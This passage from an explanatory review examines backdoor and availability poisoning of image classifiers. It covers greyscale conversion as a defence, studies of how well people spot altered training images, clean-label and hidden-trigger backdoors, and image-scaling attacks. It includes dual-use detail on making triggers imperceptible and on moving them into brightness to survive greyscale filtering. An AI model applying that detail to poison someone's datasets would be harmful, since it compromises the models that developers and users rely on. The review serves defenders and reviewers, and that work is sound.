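The reported figures differ most for the robust error-minimising poison. The 2026 figure is close to the 73.38% that Liu, Zhao and Larson measured when they converted the test images too, so the difference may come from which images each team converted. *Semantic Deep Hiding*, from 2024, also reports a lower figure for the ordinary error-minimising poison (69.29%). Greyscale clearly works against this family of poisons, but 93% is at the high end of the reported range.

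Liu, Chen and Zhang also introduce a new poison, which they compute with a linear classifier, one of the simplest models. Computing it takes about 40 seconds on a graphics processor, whereas the targeted adversarial poison takes about 11 hours. Against this poison, greyscale conversion raised accuracy only from 12.87% to 17.01%. JPEG compression at quality 10 still raised it to 76.71%, but at quality 50 accuracy reached only 50.87%.

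This result complicates the earlier account that the amount of training determines whether noise is smooth or fine. *Going Grayscale* describes another exception. Noise computed with a multi-layer perceptron, a basic network without the sliding filters of ordinary image networks, contained many fine changes across the picture. The texture of the noise seems to depend on the kind of model as well as how long it has trained. A poison that takes little computation to make is also not necessarily easy to remove.

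Another of the 2026 tests supports the idea that networks compare channels. Randomly reordering the red, green and blue channels during training raised accuracy for the error-minimising poison from 24.82% to 57.64%. Reordering keeps every pixel value, but the network can no longer depend on a fixed relationship between channels.

In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) compare five defences, not including greyscale, and rate JPEG best by their own measure of how much of a network is still learning. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) state that poisons with complex patterns often get past filters that need little computation, such as greyscale and JPEG, but they report no greyscale tests.

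Most of these studies train a network from scratch, whereas many developers start with one already trained on other pictures. When Wang, Ni and colleagues started with a pretrained network and kept its first two blocks of layers fixed, accuracy with the error-minimising poison was 64.93%, compared with 18.47% when training from scratch. They used no colour filter. Developers who work this way may have less damage to repair than the CIFAR-10 tables suggest, and so less to gain from greyscale.

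### A direct test on a backdoor

*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against Backdoor Attacks On SSL* (Satpathy, Nilaksh and Rajwade, 2024) provides the clearest test of greyscale against a backdoor. SSL is self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled pictures. The methods in this test make two altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and train the network to represent both copies similarly. A simple classifier then labels a new picture by finding the labelled pictures with the most similar representations.

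The CTRL backdoor uses a faint wave pattern that covers the whole image and lies mainly in chroma. Satpathy and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and 0.4% of those in CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. After training, they left the networks unchanged and converted only the input images to greyscale, keeping just the luma.

| Training method and images | Accuracy, colour | Attack success, colour | Accuracy, luma | Attack success, luma |
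|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, CIFAR-10 | 84.96% | 83.62% | 83.94% | 10.36% |
| BYOL, CIFAR-10 | 86.36% | 91.31% | 85.11% | 11.13% |
| SimCLR, CIFAR-100 | 49.76% | 95.50% | 47.19% | 3.22% |
| BYOL, CIFAR-100 | 51.71% | 92.93% | 48.97% | 2.98% |

On CIFAR-10, a network that ignored the trigger would score about 10% for attack success, because the researchers added the trigger to every test image, including those that already belonged to the attacker's class. Greyscale conversion therefore reduced attack success to roughly chance. On CIFAR-100, chance is about 1%, so the remaining 3% may reflect a small effect of the trigger, but an attack that weak would be of little use. Accuracy on clean images fell by one to three percentage points.

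The network's training already included greyscale pictures, because random greyscale conversion was one of the alterations that Satpathy and colleagues used to make the paired copies. It did not prevent the backdoor. Because the conversion was random, many copies would still have carried the trigger in colour. Occasional greyscale in training is therefore a poor substitute for converting every image when the network is in use. It may, however, explain why accuracy fell so little. A network trained only on colour pictures might lose more accuracy.

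The results depended heavily on how colour was removed. Satpathy and colleagues also tried the brightness measures from four other colour systems (HSV, HSL, LUV and LAB) and saw no appreciable fall in attack success. For HSV and HSL, this may be because their brightness measures can preserve changes that luma almost cancels out. The HSV measure is the largest of the three channel values. If a pixel changes from (200, 100, 60) to (208, 96, 60), its luma barely moves under the common formula, but its HSV value rises by 8 levels. The HSL measure averages the largest and smallest values, so it rises by 4.

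The researchers' explanation is that luma accounts for human perception, while these systems merely separate lightness from colour. This explanation must be incomplete, because LAB's designers also based its lightness measure on human vision. Whatever the reason, a developer who uses an image editor to remove colour should check which formula it applies.

Satpathy and colleagues also tested blurring images at random and by varying amounts during training as a defence. A backdoor is easy to learn because its trigger looks nearly the same in every poisoned image, and varying the blur makes the trigger less consistent. On CIFAR-10, attack success fell from 83.62% to 35.54% with SimCLR and from 91.31% to 19.22% with BYOL, while clean accuracy rose by about four points with both. Blur was less effective than luma conversion here, but it does not depend on the trigger being in chroma. The researchers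 recommend using both defences.

For their luma defence, they assume the attacker leaves luma mostly unchanged to keep the trigger hard to see. A chroma trigger is close to the best case for greyscale conversion, so the table shows how well conversion works when that assumption is right. An attacker who expects the conversion can put the pattern into brightness instead, as Wang, Yao and colleagues did with greyscale digits.

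### Colour shifts and the colour of the trigger

The next closest evidence comes from experiments that change an image's colours without removing them. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) reports tests with shifts in hue, contrast and saturation at four strengths. A backdoor that blended a pattern into the image kept a 100% attack success rate under all three kinds of shift. The success rate of a clean-label backdoor stayed between 96.4% and 99.1% under changes of hue and contrast. The strongest hue shift harmed ordinary classification more than it weakened either attack, reducing accuracy on clean images to 86.9%.

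Reducing saturation moves every colour towards grey, so these tests resemble partial greyscale conversion. But a network may need only a little remaining colour to recognise a coloured trigger. A hue shift would barely change a trigger that had little colour to begin with. The results show that colour shifts are a weak defence against these two backdoors, but they don't show what complete conversion would do to a trigger that depends on colour.

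The colour of the trigger can also affect how well a backdoor works. *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (2022) describes an attack that uses a network to hide a small trigger picture inside each poisoned image. The attack first converts the trigger picture to greyscale, because one channel is easier to hide and recover than three. In a test on ten ImageNet classes, the attack success rate was 94.2% with greyscale trigger pictures and 52.7% with colour ones.

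This result shows that an effective trigger can start out with no colour. However, hiding a greyscale picture in an image is different from converting the poisoned image to greyscale. The hiding network may spread the picture over all three colour channels, so the result does not show whether the trigger would survive conversion. Nor does it show that colourless triggers work better in general, since the advantage may come from this particular way of hiding them.

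Evasion attacks suggest that attackers who know of the greyscale filter may be able to get around it. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019) tests an attack that changes the colours of an image given to a trained model. Training CIFAR-10 networks on greyscale images was not a viable defence, because it reduced both accuracy on clean images and resistance to almost all the attacks compared. The colour attack can still change luma after chroma is removed.

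*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) presents an evasion attack that changes only chroma, so greyscale conversion might be expected to stop it. The paper argues that conversion may still be counterproductive because it lowers accuracy on both clean and altered images. This objection is weaker for backdoors, since Satpathy and colleagues measured only small losses. An evasion attacker can also tailor each image to the finished model, including its greyscale step, whereas someone who poisons a dataset has to choose a pattern before knowing how the developer will process the images.

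### Patches and other untested cases

No published study appears to have compared how greyscale conversion affects patch, blended-image, warping and chroma triggers in ordinary supervised training. The literature on backdoors is large, so a little-known one could exist. For now, expectations about most triggers are based on the luma formula and on analogies with availability poisons.

The yellow square on a stop sign is the most important untested case. If a developer converts the images to greyscale before training, the yellow square becomes a light square, which the network can probably learn just as well, as networks have learned the bright pixel on greyscale digits.

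Converting only the images given to a trained model to greyscale could have a different effect. The model learned from a yellow square and would now receive a light grey one with the same edges. The backdoor would still work if the model relied mainly on those edges, but the attack success rate might fall sharply if it relied on the colour. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* does not establish exactly how a change in a trigger's appearance affects attack success, so this case needs an experiment.

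Converting images to greyscale before training should remove nearly all of a trigger confined to chroma, but if the attacker has also changed the labels, the wrong labels remain. A stop sign labelled "speed limit" would still be in the training set, but without the pattern that connects it to other poisoned images. At a poisoning rate of 1%, these mislabelled images would probably have the same effect as a small number of ordinary labelling mistakes.

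The effect of greyscale conversion is hardest to predict for faint noise in both brightness and colour. The results for error-minimising poison suggest that conversion can defeat smooth coloured noise even when some of it survives as brightness. But fine-grained noise can keep its effect after conversion, as the targeted adversarial poison did. A noise trigger could behave like either poison, depending on how the attacker made it.

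It is also harder to confirm that greyscale conversion has worked against a backdoor than against an availability poison, because accuracy on clean images would be much the same with or without the backdoor. Measuring the attack success rate requires images carrying the trigger, and a developer using greyscale as a precaution usually has none.

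## Studies of people trying to spot altered images

A developer with no known examples of images carrying a trigger can still search the data for them by eye. Researchers have measured how often people spot altered images, and the results range from nearly always to no better than guessing. Much of this variation comes from the triggers, but some comes from what the viewers knew and how the researchers counted mistakes.

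### Twenty attacks and three kinds of viewer

Papers that propose an attack often claim that people can't see it, but Liu and colleagues found very few that had tested this with human participants. For *Hide and Seek*, they re-created 20 attacks, ten evasion and ten backdoor, and applied them to six image datasets: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, German traffic signs and three sets of digits. Computer science students at three institutions filled in 1,526 questionnaires, making 30,369 judgements in total.

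The questionnaire had three versions, for reviewers with different amounts of information. In the first, students saw 20 pairs of pictures, most of them an original beside its altered copy, and said whether the pictures in each pair looked identical. Only someone who holds the original dataset could check images this way. In the second, students saw three clean pictures from a collection and then judged 20 others from it, one at a time, as benign or suspicious. The third left out the clean examples, so students were in the position of someone who has downloaded unfamiliar data.

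The table gives the detection rate, the share of altered images that students flagged. The last row gives the false alarm rate, the share of clean images that they flagged. Where the table shows a range, Liu and colleagues report one range for several conditions.

| Images | Original alongside | Clean examples shown | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All altered images | 75.9% | 62.2% | 67.9% |
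| Patches | 92.7% | 89.0% | 89–92% |
| Noise from backdoor attacks | 70–80% | 70–80% | 70–80% |
| Noise from evasion attacks | 62.0% | 49.4% | 49–61% |
| Whole-image changes | 72.9% | about 50% | 53.7% |
| – colour filter only | 98.6% | 33–39% | 33–39% |
| – warping only | 28.5% | 17.8% | 32.6% |
| Clean images (false alarms) | 5.23% | 12.46% | 23.70% |

Students found about nine in ten patches, the study's best results for visual inspection. Having the original image for comparison made little difference, probably because a patch stands out from the picture around it. The easiest patch to spot was a square whose pattern the attacker computes from the network's responses, which students detected about 99% of the time in all three conditions. The yellow square on a stop sign is also a patch.

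Noise was harder to see, but noise from backdoor attacks was easier to see than noise from evasion attacks. The backdoor noise was also stronger, and *Hide and Seek* reports that two of the three noise backdoors changed colour values by about 11 levels out of 255 (the root-mean-square change), while the evasion attacks averaged about 6. Liu and colleagues explain that a backdoor trigger has to be distinctive enough for a network to learn, whereas an evasion attack only has to mislead a trained network. One of the three noise backdoors was a clean-label attack, and Liu and colleagues conclude that students could readily detect such attacks, with or without clean examples.

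Nearly every student noticed the colour filter's tint when the original picture was next to it, but only about a third flagged it without the original. The share who recognised the filter as tampering is lower still, because students also flagged 12% to 24% of the clean pictures.

Warping was the hardest backdoor to find in all three conditions. With clean examples on screen, students flagged 17.8% of the warped pictures and 12.46% of the clean ones, a difference of about five percentage points. Seeing the original alongside each picture increased the difference to 23 points, but students still missed most of the warped pictures.

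### Why detection rose without clean examples

The average detection rate was higher with no reference than with three clean examples. Liu and colleagues had expected the opposite, and they take the result as evidence against the claim that people who don't know the dataset easily miss altered images.

If students judged 100 altered and 100 clean pictures, removing the clean examples would lead them to catch about six more altered pictures but wrongly flag about 11 more clean ones. This suggests that they had become readier to call any picture suspicious, rather than better at spotting altered ones.

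Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such judgements, separates a viewer's ability from the viewer's readiness to say "suspicious":

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, and a d′ of 0 means guessing. The averages above give a d′ of about 1.5 with clean examples and 1.2 without them, so the students were worse at telling the two kinds of picture apart when they had no clean examples. For warping, d′ is about 0.25 in both conditions, even though the detection rate nearly doubled. These values are rough because they come from averages over many people and pictures, but they agree with the simple count. The additional false alarms would matter even more in a real dataset, where clean images usually far outnumber poisoned ones.

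The false alarm rate depended strongly on the pictures. It was highest for MNIST-M, which merges handwritten digits with patches of colour photographs. Students flagged 30.3% of its clean images with examples and 48.8% without. For ImageNet, the rate stayed below 5.5% in every condition. Most people know what an ordinary photograph looks like, so clean examples help much more with checking small, odd-looking pictures.

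### Image size and busy content

Liu and colleagues also found that small patches of fixed size were harder to spot in ImageNet pictures than in smaller pictures from other collections. A square of 4 by 4 pixels covers 1.6% of a CIFAR-10 picture but only 0.03% of an ImageNet picture of the usual size. The questionnaires probably increased the difference, because they enlarged the small pictures to four times their original size and slightly shrank the ImageNet ones. A reviewer who zooms in on large photographs might do better than the students.

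Blended pictures and warps were also harder to find in ImageNet. Noise was less noticeable in ImageNet's complex scenes and easy to see on plain areas such as a blue sky or a white wall. Detection rates were high for most attacks on computer-drawn digits, which have a simple foreground and a clean background. A reviewer who has time for only some of the images in a class could therefore start with those that have large plain areas, unless the attacker has deliberately chosen busy images.

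### How attack papers test human viewers

Most other human tests come from researchers proposing their own attack. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) introduced the warping trigger and a test that later papers have copied or adapted. They took 25 traffic-sign pictures, made an altered copy of each, mixed the 50 together and asked 40 people whether each was genuine. Beforehand, they told the participants how the attack worked and what its traces looked like. They repeated the test with four older triggers: a patch, a blended picture, a pattern of stripes and a fake reflection.

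They measured the fooling rate, here the percentage of wrong answers, which was 28.0% for warping and no more than 7.7% for any older trigger. Participants accepted 38.6% of the warped signs as genuine and rejected 17.4% of the genuine ones, and the 28.0% is the average of these two figures. In the terms used by Liu and colleagues, the detection rate was 61.4% and the false alarm rate was 17.4%.

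Nguyen and Tran call the trigger imperceptible and note that 38.6% is not far from the 50% expected from random guessing. But people who guessed would also have rejected half of the genuine signs, and these participants rejected only about one in six, so they had clearly noticed something. Nguyen and Tran give two examples of warps that people often detected. One made a round sign not quite round, and the other slightly curved the right edge of a sign.

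The participants caught two to three times the share of warps that the students in *Hide and Seek* did. This may be because they knew what to look for and each set of 50 contained only one kind of alteration, whereas the students faced a mixture of attacks. Traffic signs also have standard shapes, which makes a bent edge easier to recognise. Because each set included both versions of every sign, an attentive participant could also have compared them. No one has tested these explanations separately, but a reviewer can easily learn what each kind of trigger looks like before starting.

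In *BppAttack*, Wang, Zhai and Ma repeated the test for a trigger that reduces the number of colours in a picture. The trigger rounds each channel from 256 levels to 32, which by itself changes a value by about 4 at most. It then passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours, a technique called dithering, to prevent visible bands in smooth areas. Forty participants misjudged 50.7% of the altered signs and 48.1% of the clean ones, or 49.4% overall, which is about the error rate expected from guessing.

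The same experiment also tested warping. Participants were wrong about 42.0% of the warped signs and 21.8% of the clean ones. *BppAttack* lists the overall error rate as 30.9%, but the two figures average 31.9%, so the table probably contains a small error. Either rate is close to Nguyen and Tran's earlier result of 28.0%.

*Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used larger pictures but far fewer people. Five trained participants judged 50 ImageNet pictures and their altered copies for each attack. The fooling rate was 49.5% for the attack the paper proposes, 11.6% for a colour filter and 6.4% for a patch.

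The results for filtered pictures also suggest that preparation helps. Trained participants detected 87.2% of the filtered pictures and wrongly flagged 10.4% of the clean ones. The students in *Hide and Seek* found only 33% to 39% of filtered pictures when they didn't have the original. The two studies used different filters and pictures, so preparation may account for only part of the gap.

Zhang and colleagues also tested CTRL, the mainly chroma trigger that greyscale conversion almost disabled in Satpathy and colleagues' experiments. The five participants viewed the images in colour. They detected 68.8% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 27.2% of the clean ones, so people can notice this trigger in colour at least sometimes.

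Five people are too few to establish how well reviewers in general would do. Zhang and colleagues also reviewed outlying responses by hand and questioned the participants who gave them again to confirm that they had understood the task. This precaution is sensible, but it could have biased the results if participants changed their answers.

A dataset reviewer might never see the altered images from these three papers. Nguyen and Tran; Wang, Zhai and Ma; and Zhang and colleagues all assume that the attacker controls the network's training and then hands over the trained model. The victim may then have no poisoned training images to inspect, only images that the model receives later.

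### Fooling rates and chance

Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, study an attack on developers who have few training pictures and use an image generator to produce more. The attack hides a trigger in some of the generated pictures, which then enter the training set with their labels unchanged. The researchers told 20 participants about the typical features of triggers, then asked them to pick the poisoned picture out of groups of five, using 200 groups from each of three datasets. Participants picked the wrong picture 80.22% of the time.

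A fooling rate of 80% and the 49.4% in *BppAttack* both amount to guessing, because the error rate from guessing depends on the task. A person who guesses which one of m pictures is altered is wrong with probability 1 − 1/m, which is 80% for five pictures. When someone judges pictures one at a time and half are altered, random answers are wrong 50% of the time.

Dividing each fooling rate by its chance level makes the results easier to compare:

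skill = 1 − (fooling rate ÷ chance level)

Skill is 0% for guessing and 100% for perfect detection. In the one-at-a-time test with equal numbers of altered and clean pictures, skill equals the detection rate minus the false alarm rate.

| Trigger and study | Fooling rate | Chance level | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, Nguyen and Tran | 7.4% | 50% | 85% |
| Warping, Nguyen and Tran | 28.0% | 50% | 44% |
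| Mainly chroma (CTRL), Zhang and colleagues | 29.2% | 50% | 42% |
| Fewer colours, Wang, Zhai and Ma | 49.4% | 50% | 1% |
| Proposed attack, Zhang and colleagues | 49.5% | 50% | 1% |
| Generated images, Xiang and colleagues | 80.22% | 80% | 0% |

For comparison, the students in *Hide and Seek* had a skill of only 5% for warping with clean examples and 9% with no reference.

The overall fooling rate is also more informative than the rate for only the altered images. A lazy participant who calls every picture clean is fooled by all the altered ones but still judges half of all the pictures correctly. A paper that gave only the rate for altered images could therefore make an easily visible trigger look perfectly hidden. Nguyen and Tran; Wang, Zhai and Ma; and Zhang and colleagues all give both rates, so readers can check for this.

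Asking participants to pick the one poisoned picture from a group of five prevents them from calling every picture clean. However, this method doesn't measure false alarms, and a real reviewer doesn't know in advance that exactly one picture in five is poisoned.

The result from Xiang and colleagues looks statistically solid. If every participant judged every group, each dataset had 4,000 answers, and luck would typically shift its fooling rate by about 0.6 percentage points. The three rates were 80.78%, 80.43% and 79.45%, about as close to 80% as guessing would produce. But the participants may have had a harder task than people checking photographs because, as Xiang and colleagues point out, generated pictures contain flaws of their own that make a trigger more difficult to identify.

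The colour-reducing trigger had an attack success rate of 99.91% on CIFAR-10, while viewers did no better than chance. The trigger in generated images succeeded 98.27% of the time on a small sample of CIFAR-10 and 71.74% on average over six datasets. These results weaken an argument in *Hide and Seek*, where Liu and colleagues doubted that changes too weak for people to see could reliably trigger a response from a network.

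Both successful attacks had a drawback for the attacker. Wang, Zhai and Ma needed a special training procedure because a model trained in the ordinary way had trouble learning such a faint trigger, and an attacker who can only contribute images to a dataset could not impose that procedure. Xiang and colleagues poisoned 20% of the images in the target class, which is a large share but gives a reviewer little help if none of the poisoned images looks wrong.

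### Can similarity scores replace human viewers?

Tests with people are slow, so many attack papers rely on scores that compare an altered image with its original. One of the most common is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² ÷ MSE)

MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared changes in the colour values. If every value changes by 8, MSE is 64 and PSNR is about 30 decibels. A higher PSNR means the images are more similar, and doubling every change lowers it by about 6 decibels.

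Liu and colleagues calculated 24 such scores and compared each score's ranking of the attacks with how often students detected each attack. The table shows the strength of this relationship for four of the scores, ignoring its direction, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect match between the rankings). LPIPS compares how a neural network represents the two images. The spectral angle measures how far each pixel's mix of colours has shifted, regardless of brightness.

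| Score | All attacks, original alongside | All attacks, clean examples | All attacks, no reference | Noise only, clean examples | Noise only, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Spectral angle | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Largest single change | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The scores predicted detection well when students saw the original next to the altered copy, as expected, because the scores also compare the two. They were much less useful when students had to decide whether a picture looked natural without seeing the original, as reviewers usually must.

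PSNR measures how much an image has changed and takes no account of whether the result looks odd. The colour filter had an average PSNR of 12.6 decibels, the lowest of all the attacks, but most students accepted the filtered pictures when they couldn't see the originals. The black-and-white corner square from the BadNets attack scored 25.2, and its mean squared error was about a thirteenth of the filter's, yet it belongs to the family of attacks that students nearly always spotted.

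Warping had a mean squared error of 45.9, almost the same as the 45.1 for one of the evasion attacks that add noise. But with the original image beside the altered one, students detected only 28.5% of warps, compared with an average of 62.0% for evasion noise.

Within the noise family, the scores worked much better, even when people weren't shown the original image. Someone comparing two noise triggers can reasonably expect the one with the higher PSNR to be harder to see. The largest change to any pixel value, which a perturbation limit controls, was almost useless for ranking noise attacks. Most of the evasion attacks used the same limit of 8 out of 255, so this measure varied little between them. The result therefore doesn't mean that noise would stay equally hard to see if the limit were raised. Liu and colleagues conclude that noise at a limit of 8 is generally too strong to go unnoticed.

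The spectral angle, which measures a change in colour, was among the three best predictors when the original was shown alongside. Greyscale conversion would discard much of that change. The students may not have been relying on colour, though, since an attack that shifts colours strongly may also change brightness strongly.

The study by Zhang and colleagues allows a rough independent check of whether PSNR scores predict how often people are fooled. Among the four attacks with average PSNRs of about 30 or more, fooling rates rose with the score: 25.0%, 25.6%, 29.2% and 49.5%. Among three attacks with scores between 11 and 16, fooling rates fell as the score rose. This fits the idea that scores are useful for faint changes and unreliable for obvious ones, but it is only suggestive, because the scores came mostly from small pictures and the human judgements from ImageNet.

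The scores also largely fail to reflect image content. Liu and colleagues found very similar patterns of scores across all six collections, although students' detection rates varied considerably between them. A PSNR measured on busy photographs is a poor guide to whether a viewer would notice the same noise on a plain background.

### Differences from a real review

In each comparison run by researchers proposing an attack, their own attack was the hardest to see. They could choose its settings and decide how to re-create the competing attacks, and papers with disappointing human tests may never be published. The results for older triggers, especially patches, are somewhat more trustworthy because several teams got similar ones. *Hide and Seek* is also more independent because it was not written to promote an attack.

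The students in this study may not resemble professional reviewers, however. They took a median of 91 seconds to judge 20 pairs and 66 seconds to judge 20 single pictures with clean examples, or between three and five seconds per judgement. People might spot more alterations if they spent longer on each judgement, and fewer by their third hour of checking, but none of these studies tested people for that long.

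Attentive viewers can be hard to find. Liu and colleagues first tried to recruit paid workers through the website Amazon Mechanical Turk, and included pairs of identical pictures and pairs of completely different ones to check that the workers were paying attention. In 200 questionnaires, workers called about half of each kind "different", so their answers were practically random. A company that pays outsiders to inspect a dataset should mix in some obviously altered pictures, or it may mistake inattention for evidence that the dataset is clean.

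Altered pictures were also far more common in these tests than in most poisoned datasets. They made up about 90% of the pairs in the side-by-side version of *Hide and Seek*, half of the pictures in the traffic-sign tests and a fifth in the test with generated images. A reviewer who has just seen 500 clean pictures may look less carefully at the next one than a viewer who knows that half are altered.

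The participants judged only how the pictures looked, while a reviewer with a labelled dataset can also check the labels. Many of the tested attacks, including patches and warping, use wrong labels when an attacker poisons a dataset with them. A reviewer could notice the wrong label even when a warp is nearly invisible, so the detection rates probably understate how well a reviewer could detect these attacks.

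The test results also apply only when the viewer sees the same image the model will learn from. In an image-scaling attack the viewer does not, because a different picture appears when software shrinks the file. Inspecting a trigger that software has reconstructed from a model is a separate task with its own success rates.

None of these studies gave viewers greyscale versions of the pictures, though other studies may have. The results in colour indicate where greyscale could make a difference. People already find patches about nine times in ten, so there is little room for improvement. Students missed a fifth or more of the noise backdoors, which leaves more room, and greyscale should in theory help most with noise in brightness. A study could test this by showing one group the colour pictures and another group both versions, then comparing detection and false alarm rates.

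## Poisoned images that give the viewer nothing to see

The people in those tests missed changes that were on the screen, so more time or better preparation might have helped. More time helps much less when every altered picture has the right label, when the training images do not contain the trigger, or when the model receives a different picture from the one the viewer sees. Each of these problems needs a different remedy.

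### When every label is right

A reviewer can spot a poisoned image by its wrong label, such as a stop sign in the "speed limit" folder, without noticing the yellow square. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tested how well wrong labels expose poisoned images. They repeated Gu and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10, using a small black-and-white pattern in one corner as the trigger. The 50,000 training images included 100 poisoned ones, most of them with the wrong label. They then trained a separate classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank the whole training set by how badly each label fitted its picture. The 300 worst fits included about 20 of the poisoned images.

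A random sample of 300 would contain 0.6 poisoned images on average, so the ranking found about 33 times as many. It still left about 80 in the set, and Turner and colleagues found that 75 are enough for this attack to work. Deleting only the images that the filter turns up is therefore not enough, but a reviewer who sees the same corner pattern on 20 wrongly labelled pictures can look for it in the rest.

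Clean-label poisoning uses correctly labelled images, so a viewer has no wrong label to notice. The simplest version adds the pattern to pictures that already belong to the attacker's target class, such as birds labelled "bird", but it hardly works. Even with the pattern on 25% of a class's images, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. The network can recognise a bird by its ordinary features, so learning the pattern helps little.

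The attack became much stronger when Turner and colleagues also made the pictures slightly harder for a network to recognise, so that it relied on the pattern instead. A person would still see a bird. With 75 such images, or 1.5% of the class, the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time for half of the classes. Accuracy on clean images did not appear to change.

These pictures look slightly blurred or slightly noisy, depending on the method. The researchers' noise limit allows a root-mean-square change of about 5.4 levels out of 255, close to the average for the evasion noise in *Hide and Seek*. Students flagged that noise about half the time when they couldn't see the original. In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, an earlier version of the work, the same three researchers argue that ordinary datasets contain plenty of poor pictures, so a few more are unlikely to raise suspicion. They report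 that all the images they inspected matched their labels, but they did not test this with independent viewers, and a picture can match its label and still look tampered with.

The corner pattern can be much fainter in the training images than in the images that later activate the backdoor. Turner and colleagues reduced it from solid black and white to a change of 16 levels, and the attack still worked with 300 poisoned images, or 6% of the class. When they put the full-strength pattern on the test images, it succeeded almost every time in the cases where the faint one had succeeded more than 20% of the time. Someone who checks only the training data may therefore be looking for a much weaker version of the trigger.

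Without wrong labels to guide the search, a reviewer has to compare pictures within a class for details that recur for no good reason, such as the same marks in the corners of unrelated bird photographs. Viewing enlarged crops of the same corner from many images side by side should make a repeated pattern easier to notice. Software that searches feature space can help choose which images to view first. Randomly cropping and flipping the pictures during training is a less dependable remedy. It made a pattern in one corner essentially useless, but a pattern repeated in all four corners worked better than before.

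Greyscale conversion does not change the labels, and it has little effect on this trigger because the pattern changes red, green and blue by the same amount. It might weaken the attack by weakening the noise that makes the pictures hard to recognise, but Turner and colleagues did not test this.

### When the training images do not contain the trigger

A patient reviewer could still find the corner pattern, because it is in the training images. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor without including the trigger in any training image.

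The attack depends on feature space, where a network represents each image as a list of numbers just before it assigns a class. Two pictures that look nothing alike to a person can have very similar lists. In one test, the poisoned images looked like French bulldogs and were labelled as such, but the network represented them much like warplanes with a small coloured patch. During training, the network came to associate that region of feature space with French bulldogs. A warplane picture with the patch falls in the same region, so the network tends to classify it as a French bulldog.

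A reviewer cannot find the patch in these training images because it does not appear in them. In the main experiment, Saha and colleagues added 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones from the target class, the class the attacker wants the model to choose. They retrained only the last layer of an existing network to tell two ImageNet classes apart. The patch, a square of random colours, covered just under 2% of the picture.

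Over ten random pairs of classes, the poisoned networks averaged 98.2% accuracy on clean images, compared with 99.3% for clean networks. On pictures with the patch, their accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 98.7% for the clean networks. Poisoning with visible patches and wrong labels reduced accuracy on patched pictures to 42.4%, so hiding the trigger made the attack only slightly less effective.

The attack was less effective when the network had more classes. With 20 classes, it succeeded on 69.3% of patched pictures from one chosen class. When the patch was meant to work on pictures from every class, the success rate was 30.7%, compared with 5% for random guessing. With 1,000 classes and 400 poisoned images, the rate for one chosen class was 36%.

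The poisoned images contain faint noise. Saha and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16 out of 255, twice the common limit, and describe the result as almost impossible to detect by manual inspection. They support this with example pictures but did not test it on viewers. The claim looks too strong, given how often students in *Hide and Seek* noticed the noise from backdoor attacks. However, the attack works almost as well with a limit of 8, where accuracy on patched pictures was 46.0%, only slightly higher than with a limit of 16.

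A reviewer should therefore look for unexplained grain in plain areas, not a recognisable shape. The grain would identify suspicious images but not show what the trigger looks like. If the images come from a known public collection, comparing them with a trusted copy is more reliable because it exposes any alteration.

Retraining more of the network also helps. In another test, accuracy on patched pictures was 50.4% when Saha and colleagues retrained only the last layer and 64.6% when they retrained the last three. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) reports that the original attack doesn't work on networks trained from scratch. But it introduces a successor that does, so training from scratch is no longer a dependable defence.

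The patch has to appear in plain view when the attacker uses the backdoor. Students also spotted patches more reliably than other kinds of trigger. A developer can save the images that the model receives in use and have someone check those that led to surprising answers. This may come too late to prevent the first wrong decision, but it is probably the best chance of seeing the trigger itself.

Greyscale conversion cannot reveal a patch that the training images do not contain. Used as a filter, it might disrupt the attack, because it changes the noise and therefore how the network represents the poisoned images. But enough noise might survive as changes in brightness for the attack to work. Saha and colleagues did not test conversion, and an attacker who expected it could allow for it. In images given to the trained network, the patch would usually still be visible after conversion.

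### When the model receives a different picture

Many networks accept pictures of only one size, often 224 by 224 pixels, so software has to shrink larger photographs first. Some shrinking methods ignore most of the original. If a photograph measures 2,240 by 2,240 pixels, the simplest method keeps one pixel from each block of 10 by 10, so the model receives only one per cent of the original pixels.

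An image-scaling attack exploits this by changing mainly the pixels that the software will use. At full size, the changes are scattered dots that a viewer may overlook. After shrinking, they can form a completely different picture. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) shows that they can also add a small trigger, such as a black square, to an otherwise unchanged picture. A reviewer could study the full-size photograph closely without seeing the trigger that the model will learn from.

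In *Image Scaling Attack Simulation*, Kelly, Flanery and Chamon (2024) surveyed 78 qualifying participants, who averaged about three years' experience in computer science but less than five months in industry. The researchers asked them to work out why a network was doing badly at telling cats from dogs, and showed them some of its training images, all altered so that shrinking would turn a dog into a cat or the reverse.

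On average, participants ranked the training images as the most likely cause of the problem. But only two of the 78 said someone had tampered with the images, and another five mentioned noise. Others suggested, for example, that the dogs had too many cat-like features. When the researchers asked later, 48.72% said they had considered an attack, which is hard to reconcile with how few had mentioned one.

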